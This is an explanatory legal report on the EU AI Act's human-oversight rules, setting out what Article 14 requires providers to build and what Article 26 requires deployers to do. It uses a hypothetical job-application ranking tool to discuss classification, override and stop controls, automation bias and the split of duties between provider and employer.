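# Human oversight in the EU AI Act: the provider's design duty under Article 14 and the deployer's duty under Article 26

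## The AI Act's roles and rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules are stricter for uses of AI that pose more risk. It bans a few practices and allows a larger class of "high-risk" systems to be sold if they meet a long list of requirements, including human oversight. People must be able to watch such a system while it runs, and to disregard its output or stop it. Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign suitable people to do so.

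To see the split in hiring, suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks them. An employer with several hundred applicants for one post buys it and tells two recruiters to check the results before anyone gets an interview or a rejection. The tool shows a score beside each name and lists the best matches first. The recruiters can open any application, move a candidate up or down, or ignore the ranking. They formally make the decision, but whether they make it in practice depends partly on the software firm, which chose what the screen shows, and partly on the employer, which chooses how many applications each recruiter must review each day.

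### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

The software firm is the *provider*. Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. The employer is the *deployer*, meaning an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. The two recruiters are neither. The Act has no short name for the natural persons assigned to oversee a system, so this report calls them *overseers*.

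A company's role depends on what it does with a particular system, so one company can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so an employer that builds a ranking tool in-house is both its provider and its deployer. A deployer can also become a provider unintentionally. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if an employer buys a general chatbot whose supplier has clearly ruled out hiring uses and then uses it to rank applicants, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including those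 under Article 14.

The ranking tool may well contain a language model from a third company. The Act calls this a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Act's definition of "provider" also covers companies that develop such models and place them on the market, but Article 14 applies to high-risk AI *systems*. The company that supplies the model (the *model provider*) is not the provider of the ranking tool unless it also supplies the tool. If the recruiters cannot understand the scores on their screen, the software firm is responsible under Article 14 and cannot pass that duty to the model provider. However, the Act will require the two companies to agree in writing on the information and help that the firm needs.

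### What makes a system high-risk

A system can enter the high-risk class through product law or through a list of uses. The product route, in Article 6(1), concerns AI that serves as a safety component of a product under one of the EU laws in Annex I, or that is itself such a product, where the product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. (A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before sale, that something meets the legal requirements.) The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The list of uses is in Annex III, which spans eight areas:

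- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only the listed uses count as high-risk. Under employment, point 4(a) covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, and explicitly includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The ranking tool clearly falls under this point.

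Classification under Annex III depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends for it, as stated in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The provider writes all of these documents, so it initially classifies its own product, supervised by the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems and enforce the Act. In its draft, the European Commission takes the view that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the provider's examples and product positioning promote those same uses.

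Under the European Commission's draft, a recruitment tool can count as high-risk even if it only advises and recruiters make the decision. The part on Annex III states that intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" and that a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. In one worked example, almost identical to the case above, a tool matches and ranks candidates and produces scores, "top 5" lists and labels such as "high fit" for recruiters, who keep full discretion to review and override them. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision and could push down or exclude, for example, candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. It is enough that the tool's output appreciably influences the process, even if it does not settle who gets the job.

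This reading seems right, because the alternative would be circular. Oversight is one of the requirements that follow from being in the high-risk class. If promising a human reviewer took a system out of that class, a provider could avoid the duty to make review workable by announcing that review would happen. It would also avoid the requirements on data, accuracy and documentation.

Human involvement does matter in one corner of the classification. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that has only a minor part in the decision. The system must fit at least one of four descriptions:

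- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a task that is merely preparatory to an assessment.

The steps people take before and after the system runs can help show that its task is that small. Software that converts CVs into one file format, or sorts degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight, could qualify.

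The ranking tool could not qualify for an exemption. In the Commission's reading, software that attaches a score or rank to its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and software that produces a specific recommendation about a case does more than prepare for the decision. The Act also never exempts a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like someone's reliability or performance at work. A tool could hardly score applicants without doing this. The firm could not avoid the rules by splitting the tool into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess the combined modules as a single system. It treats AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose the same way.

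All of this is based on a draft that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, listed 23 July as the closing date for comments. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Some details of the exemptions may change, but the draft's position on ranking tools seems unlikely to be reversed, because Annex III describes them so directly.

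### Requirements on the product, duties on the user

The Act treats a high-risk system much as EU law treats a lift or a medical device. The law sets requirements for the product, the provider shows before sale that the product meets them, and a CE marking indicates that it does. According to the draft guidelines, the system must conform when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, even if no one is using it yet. For a hiring tool, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside assessment bodies currently have a role in only one Annex III area, biometrics.

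The deployer's duties are separate from the provider's and begin later. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

This order of events causes no trouble for most product requirements. A saw guard, for example, works in much the same way in every workshop. Human oversight is an unusual product requirement because it depends partly on the person using the product. When the software firm assesses its tool, no employer has bought it yet, and nobody has chosen the two recruiters, trained them or set their targets. The firm can check whether the tool would let a reasonably capable person understand and overrule a score, and it can write down what employers should do, but it cannot check whether these two recruiters will open the applications at the bottom of the list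 when they are busy.

One well-known reason to worry that they won't is automation bias, the tendency to rely, or rely too much, on the output of an automated system. A recruiter with this bias passes over a strong application or advances a weak one because of how the tool ranked it.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides responsibility unevenly and that its focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. In the hiring case, the employer determines the context, including the workload, the deadline, and whether a manager complains when a recruiter departs from the ranking. A warning about automation bias in the provider's manual does not change these conditions.

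### When the duties start to apply

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Under the original Act, the rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and both oversight articles. These sections will now apply to Annex III systems, such as the ranking tool, from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

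The legislators' stated reasons were that national authorities were being set up late and that the harmonised standards were also late. A company that follows these European technical standards is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. A firm designing the recruiters' screen today therefore has no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow.

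The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies. Since February 2025, it has required providers and deployers to attend to their staff's AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty, so companies must now "take measures to support" the development of that literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The employer should therefore be teaching its recruiters something about the tool, but Article 4 does not give them authority to overrule the ranking or require the firm to build a way to do so.

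The later dates will not bring every system under the rules either. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is. If the software firm sells its first copy in November 2027 and does not change the design, it may keep selling the tool in 2028 and later without meeting Article 14. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so employers who use the unchanged tool also seem to be exempt from Article 26. Vendors update software often, so the scope of the exemption will depend on which updates the authorities regard as significant. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

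The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit how certain articles, including Article 14, apply to AI in regulated products where the sector's own safety law protects people equally well. It removes machinery from the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation.

The delay also limits evidence about the rules' effects, because no provider has yet had to prove that a product satisfies Article 14 and no authority has had the power to find that one does not. Evidence about how people oversee automated systems therefore has to come from experiments and from decision systems that organisations used before these rules.

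Because the Act splits duties between provider and deployer, that evidence bears on whether a system can satisfy Article 14 and still go without effective oversight. The wording leaves room for this. Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, so a tool with clear explanations and a working override might comply even if two hurried recruiters approve whatever it recommends. A stricter reading relies on the requirement that oversight measures suit the context of use. A provider who knows that recruiters work in a hurry has arguably not designed for that context if the tool is safe only when users have plenty of time.

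## What Article 14 requires providers to build

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the design includes "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so the law covers the recruiters' screen as well as the model behind it. A second AI model that checks the first may be useful but does not satisfy the requirement by itself, because the overseers have to be people. Thorough testing before launch does not satisfy it either, because people must be able to oversee the system during use.

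The Act does not define "effectively", and for now designers have only non-binding advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide that goes through the article paragraph by paragraph and suggests measures for each. The agency says that interfaces for monitoring AI systems are usually still at an early stage, and that they have to serve non-technical staff as well as engineers. For example, a recruiter could do very little with a dashboard of error rates and server logs, even though it might be all an engineer needs.

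The recitals in the Act's preamble explain the reasons for its provisions and help courts interpret them, but create no duties of their own. *Recital 73*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for operational constraints that the system cannot override, and for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". In the ranking tool, such a constraint could be a block that stops the software from sending a rejection without a recruiter's approval. The mechanisms for guiding intervention are more demanding. If the tool lets recruiters change any score but doesn't show which scores are unreliable, they have to guess which ones to check.

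Limits of this kind may matter more for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if watching and correcting an agent is not effective enough, the effectiveness requirement obliges the provider to design the agent to work within limits that people set beforehand.

### The aim of oversight

Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore cannot use oversight as a substitute for those requirements. For example, a firm that sells recruitment software must still check whether its tool ranks women lower, even if it expects recruiters to notice.

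The aim covers foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, offer a long checklist for providers of hiring software, which academics drew up with developers and compliance staff at a bank. One of their examples of misuse is an employer who uses a tool designed for screening engineers to screen candidates for executive posts. An employer who has already paid for the tool will be tempted to do this, so the provider should plan for it, perhaps with a warning when a job description falls outside the range it tested.

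Because oversight also aims to protect fundamental rights, overseers have to look for more than inaccurate scores. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that treats its hiring tool as fair if the selection rate for every minority group is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold, yet the employer may still judge the process fair. With numbers this small, inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's threshold does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law, and that this law has so far relied more on context than on statistics.

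### Built-in measures and measures for the deployer

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An undo function is a built-in measure. An employer could carry out a weekly check in which a second recruiter reads a random sample of low-ranked applications, but the provider must identify that measure before the tool goes on the market.

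A provider could rarely comply with Article 14 by writing a long manual and building nothing, even if it read the phrase "either one or both" as allowing this. Other parts of the article require a suitable interface and the ability to override and halt the system, and a manual cannot add an override to software that lacks one. A more likely problem is that the provider leaves the difficult parts of oversight to the employer. For example, it might tell employers to train recruiters to spot near-ties in the ranking when it could have marked them on the screen.

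Deployers must implement the oversight measures that providers identify for them, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and those instructions must include the measures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that Article 14 does not mandate these measures and concludes that deployers need not implement them in practice. AESIA reads the same paragraph of Article 14 as requiring deployers to implement the measures that providers supply. The paper is right about Article 14, which is addressed to providers, but its conclusion goes too far because of the separate duty in Article 26.

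### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do with the system as the provider delivers it. The last point mentions a stop button, but the list otherwise lets the designer decide which features will provide these abilities.

**Understanding and monitoring.** Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it well enough to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The firm could state on the screen which languages, professions and CV formats it has tested, and how accuracy varies between groups of applicants. Monitoring is harder to design, because a recruiter who opens one application at a time cannot see a pattern. If an update lowers the scores of everyone with a foreign degree, each low score will look normal on its own. In one of AESIA's examples, a system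 for granting social aid shows officials how consistently it treats families with similar characteristics, and recruiters would need a comparable view across applicants. They also need to know what the screen leaves out. Punzi and colleagues suggest interface elements that point out information hidden by default, such as candidates the tool has cut from the list.

**Awareness of automation bias.** Point (b) requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions, as the ranking tool does. The simplest response is a banner that says the scores may be wrong. AESIA proposes training and a "forced error mode" that tests how far users trust the system, presumably by showing them deliberate mistakes. A hiring firm would have to put these mistakes in fictitious applications, because a mistake in a real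 one could deprive the applicant of an interview.

Point (c) concerns correct interpretation of the system's output. A hiring tool's score of 82 could be a percentile among the applicants, an estimated chance of success, or a measure of how closely the wording of a CV matches the job description. According to Punzi and colleagues, current tools often compute the last of these or simply prompt a language model for a recommendation. A recruiter who reads such a score as an 82% chance of success has misread it. The checklist includes a question about how providers tell users when the difference between two candidates' scores is not statistically significant. A numbered list hides this, so the fifth candidate may get an interview and the sixth a rejection even though the tool cannot reliably distinguish them. Grouping candidates into bands would represent the results more accurately.

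Explanations can mislead too, so the checklist covers whether they accurately reflect the process that produced the output. AESIA recommends moving from general information to the particular case, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. For instance, the tool might show that an applicant would have reached the top ten with two more years of experience.

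**Overruling the output.** Point (d) covers the decision not to use the system in a particular situation and the power to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A recruiter who decides not to use the tool for one vacancy needs to be able to read the applications in an order that doesn't depend on its scores. To override a score, the recruiter needs a control whose effect lasts when the scores are recalculated. To reverse a result from last week that filtered someone out, the recruiter has to be able to find that application and put it back under consideration.

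**Intervening and stopping.** Under point (e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". What counts as a safe state depends on the system. AESIA's other example is a smart insulin pump, where cutting off the insulin could harm the patient. In hiring, a safe halt presumably means that no application disappears, no automatic message goes out, and recruiters can continue by hand. Punzi and colleagues ask which limits on delay and workload would guarantee that a person can intervene in time.

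AESIA regards points (d) and (e) as the ones that determine the level of human oversight. Without them, an overseer cannot change anything. But a recruiter who does not understand what a score means, or cannot see that something has gone wrong, has no good reason to override the score or stop the system.

### A duty to make oversight possible

Under Article 14(4), overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these five things, so the provider need not show that a particular recruiter does them. Suppose the provider lets recruiters override a score with one click, but the employer then requires a manager's signature for every override, and the recruiters soon stop overriding scores. The provider has probably still complied. Its case would be much weaker if it had built the signature requirement into the tool, because its own design would then be the obstacle to overriding.

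The word "proportionate" gives the provider further discretion. A small firm might argue that a forced error mode costs too much for software that only sorts applications. The firm carries out its own conformity assessment, so it is the first to judge that argument, although an authority may later disagree. The same word can also support stricter requirements, because losing a job opportunity is serious for an applicant, and a provider can't easily refuse cheap measures, such as marking near-ties, on grounds of cost.

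Recital 73 uses stronger language than the binding text. It states that the measures the provider identifies should, where appropriate, "guarantee" that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. A software firm cannot guarantee this for recruiters who work for another company, and the binding text does not require it to. Article 26 gives that task to the deployer. The recital makes more sense as a reason for the provider to state what competence and authority people need to oversee its tool.

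### The criticism of the automation-bias clause

Point (b) covers only awareness of automation bias, which is weak even for an enabling duty because awareness is only a step towards resisting the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a more ambitious European Parliament opinion from the Act's legislative history, which cited experiments and called for training, safety by design and meaningful oversight to "overcome" automation bias. Recital 73 does not mention the bias.

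Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to tell people that automation bias exists. They also object that it points to the wrong remedies. The psychological literature links automation bias to the interface, but also to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty, the social environment and whether people have to account for their decisions. Halving the number of applications a recruiter reviews each day might reduce the bias without making the recruiter any more aware of it, so this measure would fall outside the wording of point (b).

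Laux and Ruschemeier accept that a provider cannot control someone else's workplace. In their account, the provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions, and these are arguably the factors that point (b) addresses. The provider's lack of control over the workplace explains why Article 14 does not regulate recruiters' workloads. It does not justify the banner, however, because the interface is one of the causes of the bias and the firm controls it completely. Laux and Ruschemeier point to ideas from efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courts, especially in the United States, such as prompts built into the work interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks and a record of past decisions. A software firm could build most of these into its tool.

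Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider must do more than supply warnings, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and the requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the awareness measures worked. Their argument is convincing for anything the provider can influence, but it would be harsh to hold the software firm responsible for a bias that appeared only because an employer unexpectedly doubled the recruiters' quotas. They also think it plausible that Article 26, which never mentions automation bias, obliges deployers to enable awareness insofar as they control the causes.

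Enforcing the clause will be difficult because awareness is an inner state, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that, for the time being, courts would have to rely on expert testimony about the conditions of oversight, including what the overseers were told and how quickly they decided.

A provider could also make recruiters too sceptical. If the tool casts doubt on every score, they may start to discount good recommendations, and the resulting errors would harm both the employer and the applicants. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the general tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer harmonised standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that providers have to consider both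 too much trust and too little.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) requires providers to do more than enable oversight of remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The oversight measures must "ensure" that the deployer takes no action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A provider could meet this requirement by designing the system to withhold the result from the deployer's other systems until two people have logged in and confirmed the match.

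Recital 73 keeps the burden of verification light by allowing the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them to be the person operating the system. It could also be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically in its logs. But these logs would not show whether the second person had checked the result before confirming it. If the screen displays the first person's answer, the second may just agree with it, so a careful designer would hide that answer until both have decided.

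The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption removes the second check in some cases where a mistake would do the most damage. The rest of Article 14 still applies to these systems. A provider that sells in several countries may need to make the two-person step adjustable, since national laws can differ.

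### Taking part in decisions and supervising them

Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden University, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, Fink assesses effective oversight by the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. Article 14 covers these factors unevenly. Points (a) and (c) deal directly with comprehension. Points (d) and (e) provide the technical part of authority by requiring a button that works, but the employer decides whether a recruiter may press it without getting into trouble. Article 14 hardly addresses the environment, except in Article 14(3), which requires providers to consider the context of use.

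Fink also cautions that a "human in the loop" can be an engineer at the training stage, a civil servant who reviews individual outputs, or someone who can only press stop. In Fink's view, people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but they can give those affected a hearing. A recruiter is therefore poorly suited to rechecking 400 scores, but might do well at listening to a rejected applicant's objection and reopening the file. Article 14 leaves the provider to work out which of these jobs its tool should support. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

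*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two of these roles more sharply. In the first, a person is a necessary step in each decision, so no decision is made without their contribution. In the second, the process runs without the person, but they can step in to prevent, change or override its result. The paper reserves the term "human oversight" for people in the second role who are prepared and able to intervene to reduce risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking has the first role, but does not exercise human oversight in this sense.

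The two recruiters fit both descriptions. They are a gate for the hiring decision because no applicant is interviewed or rejected until they act. But the system produces the ranking without them, and they can only correct it. Baum and Laux consider this double role risky because people who help run a process may lack the distance to judge it and are exposed to automation bias. They suggest adding an independent person to review overall patterns, or designing the system to show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The ranking tool could, for instance, ask a recruiter to rate some applications before it shows their scores.

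The Act does not separate the roles this clearly. Point (b) specifically mentions systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, which suggests that the legislators expected the decision-maker to be an overseer as well. The two people who confirm a biometric match clearly decide whether it can be acted on. Baum and Laux do not present their taxonomy as an interpretation of the Act's terms, and an authority would probably accept the recruiters as overseers. The distinction is still useful to the software firm, because a recruiter deciding on one applicant needs a clear explanation of one score, while a person supervising the tool needs to see how it treats all applicants.

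## What Article 26 requires deployers to do

An employer that uses the ranking tool must comply with Article 26. Three of the article's twelve paragraphs directly concern oversight. Article 26(1) requires the employer to use the tool according to the provider's instructions, Article 26(2) covers the people it chooses as overseers, and Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise the work. The Digital Omnibus did not change any of these paragraphs. Its amendments skip from Article 25 to Article 27, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the same wording for Article 26 as the European Commission's online edition.

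### Using the system as instructed

Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Emailing the manual to the two recruiters is unlikely to be enough. For instance, if the instructions limit the tool to applications in English and German, the employer could configure its software to keep other applications out of the ranking (a technical measure) and assign someone to read them (an organisational one). Because the duty concerns the employer's arrangements, a single lapse by one recruiter would probably not breach it, but a shortcut that managers know about and tolerate probably would.

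Article 13(3) requires the instructions to include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put fundamental rights at risk, and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Some of this information comes without an instruction to follow. If the provider discloses that the tool is less accurate for applicants with career breaks, the employer learns of a weakness but not what to do about it. The employer's duty is much clearer if the provider adds that a recruiter should read those applications in full.

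If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and alert the provider or distributor and the authority.

### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's original proposal put no oversight duty directly on "users", its word for deployers, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) found somewhat strange in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Users only had to follow the provider's instructions, and competence, training and authority appeared only in the recitals. A provider willing to take regulatory risk could therefore write undemanding instructions, and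 a user who followed them would not be liable. The final Act's binding text requires all three, along with support, so a deployer must now find suitable overseers even if the instructions barely mention them.

The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) interprets them as requiring "epistemic access" and "causal power", which roughly means that overseers can find out what is going on and can change it. Competence and training mainly contribute to epistemic access, while authority and support mainly contribute to causal power.

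To be competent, the two recruiters would first need to be able to judge an application without the score, since otherwise they have nothing to compare the score with. Someone who has only hired warehouse staff may not notice that the tool has underrated a nurse with a foreign qualification. Competence in this sense depends on the vacancy, so a recruiter can be a suitable overseer for one post but not for another. The recruiters also need to know enough about discrimination to be suspicious when, say, hardly anyone over fifty reaches the top of the list.

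Training has to be about this particular tool. The recruiters should learn what its score measures, which kinds of CV it handles badly and how to retrieve an application it has filtered out. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues covers whether overseers have enough training to recognise the risks the provider has identified and to apply the oversight measures. A general course on AI would not achieve that. The training should also cover automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that measures against it are within deployers' control, even if some are expensive.

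The recruiters have authority if their decision stands when they advance a low-ranked candidate, reject the top-ranked one or set the tool aside for a vacancy. A leaked version of the 2021 draft was more specific. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, it required providers to specify organisational measures so that overseers could decide against using the system "without any reason to fear negative consequences", and it required users to follow those measures. Article 26(2) has no such phrase. An employer could give its recruiters the formal power to override a score and then count each override against them at their annual review. Such authority is arguably not the "necessary" authority that Article 26(2) requires, but the employer could contest that more easily than it could have under the leaked wording.

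Support is the vaguest of the four. It could mean a contact at the software firm who answers questions, a lawyer to consult about a suspicious pattern, or a colleague who takes over some of the cases. In its ordinary sense, the word could also include time. This reading matters because a recruiter who wants a smaller caseload would find little basis for the argument elsewhere in Article 26.

Article 26(2)'s requirements of competence, training, authority and support don't cover everything that makes a good overseer. According to Sterz and colleagues, effective oversight also depends on whether the overseer has fitting intentions. This criterion has little direct equivalent in the Act, which is concerned with what people do. A recruiter who fully understands the tool and has full power to overrule it, but doesn't care who gets the job, could still satisfy Article 26(2).

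### A duty about whom to assign

Article 26(2) requires the employer to "assign" oversight to the right people, but it does not regulate what they do once assigned. Article 14(1) requires a design that allows people to oversee the system "effectively", and neither that word nor an equivalent appears in Article 26(2). Article 26(2) also sets no number of overseers, no minimum time per case, and no share of the tool's mistakes that they must catch. If the two recruiters have all four attributes and still approve the ranking after a glance, it is hard to identify any wording in Article 26(2) that the employer has breached.

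The omissions look deliberate, because the legislators were more exact elsewhere. Article 14(5) requires two people to check a biometric match. When police use systems that identify people from recorded footage or similar material, Article 26(10) prohibits the deployer from making decisions with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. Article 26 sets no similar limit for employers. An applicant's rejection must go through people with certain qualities, but Article 26(2) does not require them to base it on anything besides the score.

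One can read effectiveness back into the paragraph through the word "necessary". Competence and support must be necessary for some purpose, most obviously the aim of oversight in Article 14(2), to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On this reading, an employer that gives one trained recruiter 2,000 applications a day has not provided the necessary support, because nobody could reduce any risk under those conditions. The argument seems sound for such extreme cases, but it would be much harder to derive a staffing ratio from it, or to show that 80 applications a day are acceptable and 120 are not.

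The duty probably also continues after the overseers are assigned. An employer provides support continuously, and training loses its value when an update changes how the tool computes its scores. An employer that chose its overseers well in 2027 and then ignored them for two years would struggle to claim that they still "have" what Article 26(2) requires.

### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

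Suppose the instructions for the ranking tool call for a second recruiter to read a random sample of low-ranked applications every week, and the employer never arranges it. The employer has otherwise chosen and supported its recruiters well, so it has complied with Article 26(2). Whether it has broken the law then depends on whether deployers must carry out the oversight measures that providers identify for them.

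Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but argue that this general duty "does not clearly extend" to establishing complex oversight mechanisms. They also argue that the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) does not fill the gap, because it requires only passive observation and suspension when risks arise. That leaves the duty to choose competent people, which they criticise as a light touch given that deployers are closest to what the system does in the real world. They begin by doubting that the duty covers complex mechanisms, but end by stating that deployers need not implement the measures at all. Their discussion of oversight also omits Article 13(3)(d), the provision hardest to reconcile with this view.

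Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to contain the provider's oversight measures, including those meant for the deployer. On the opposing reading, an employer that skips the weekly sample therefore breaches Article 26(1) by using the tool contrary to its instructions.

Few commentators have argued this second reading in full. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius assumed in 2021 that users had to follow the manual on oversight, but they were writing about a draft of the Act. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) summarises Article 14(3) as making both the provider and the deployer responsible, but doesn't explain how a paragraph on the provider's product could bind the provider's customers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* comes closer by starting from Article 26(1) and the instructions for use, but it concludes only that setting the agenda for overseeing an AI agent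 "could" be an obligation for the deployer. With so little authority for either reading, the question has to be settled from the wording of the Act.

The weakest step in the second reading is the inference that a measure is required because the instructions include it. Article 3(15) defines instructions for use as information from the provider about, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use, and that information can include optional measures. If the provider writes in the manual that customers "may wish to" read a weekly sample, an employer that declines is arguably still using the tool as instructed.

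Article 26(3) closes most of this gap. It leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and work "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The employer can therefore decide which recruiter reads the sample, and on which day. It would be odd to protect the deployer's freedom to choose how to implement the measures if it could decline to implement them at all. Article 26(1) also refers expressly to paragraph 3, which ties the duty to follow the instructions to the implementation of the measures. Article 14(3) also supports this reading, because it allows a provider to ensure oversight partly through measures that the deployer implements. Those measures could not ensure oversight if deployers could lawfully ignore them.

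Between the leaked draft and the published proposal, the rule now in Article 26(3) seems to have changed to let users decide how to carry out the provider's measures, but not whether to do so. A defender of the first reading could reply that Article 26(3) is above all about freedom, and this change offers some support and is probably the best evidence on that side. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a complete turnaround, from obliging users to follow the provider's organisational measures to emphasising users' discretion. But the proposal, like today's text, gave users this discretion to implement the measures that the provider indicates, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius still thought that users had to follow the manual.

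The second reading is therefore the better one, though the duty has limits. Article 26(1) requires "appropriate" steps, and Article 14(3)(b) covers only measures that are appropriate for a deployer to implement. The provider of an AI agent could not oblige a small customer to build a separate real-time monitoring system just by mentioning one in the manual. If the customer plainly cannot build it, the provider has identified the wrong measure and may have failed its own duty under Article 14. The doubts in *Regulating AI Agents* about complex mechanisms are thus reasonable, but they do not justify its general conclusion. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues would help a provider avoid this problem, because it covers whether the deployer's measures are feasible, whether the instructions explain how to carry them out, and whether the two companies keep exchanging feedback to improve them.

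An employer may also want to replace a measure with one it considers better, such as automatically comparing scores across groups instead of using the weekly sample. Article 26(3) covers how the employer organises its resources and activities, not which measures it uses, so the employer would be wise to get the provider's written agreement first.

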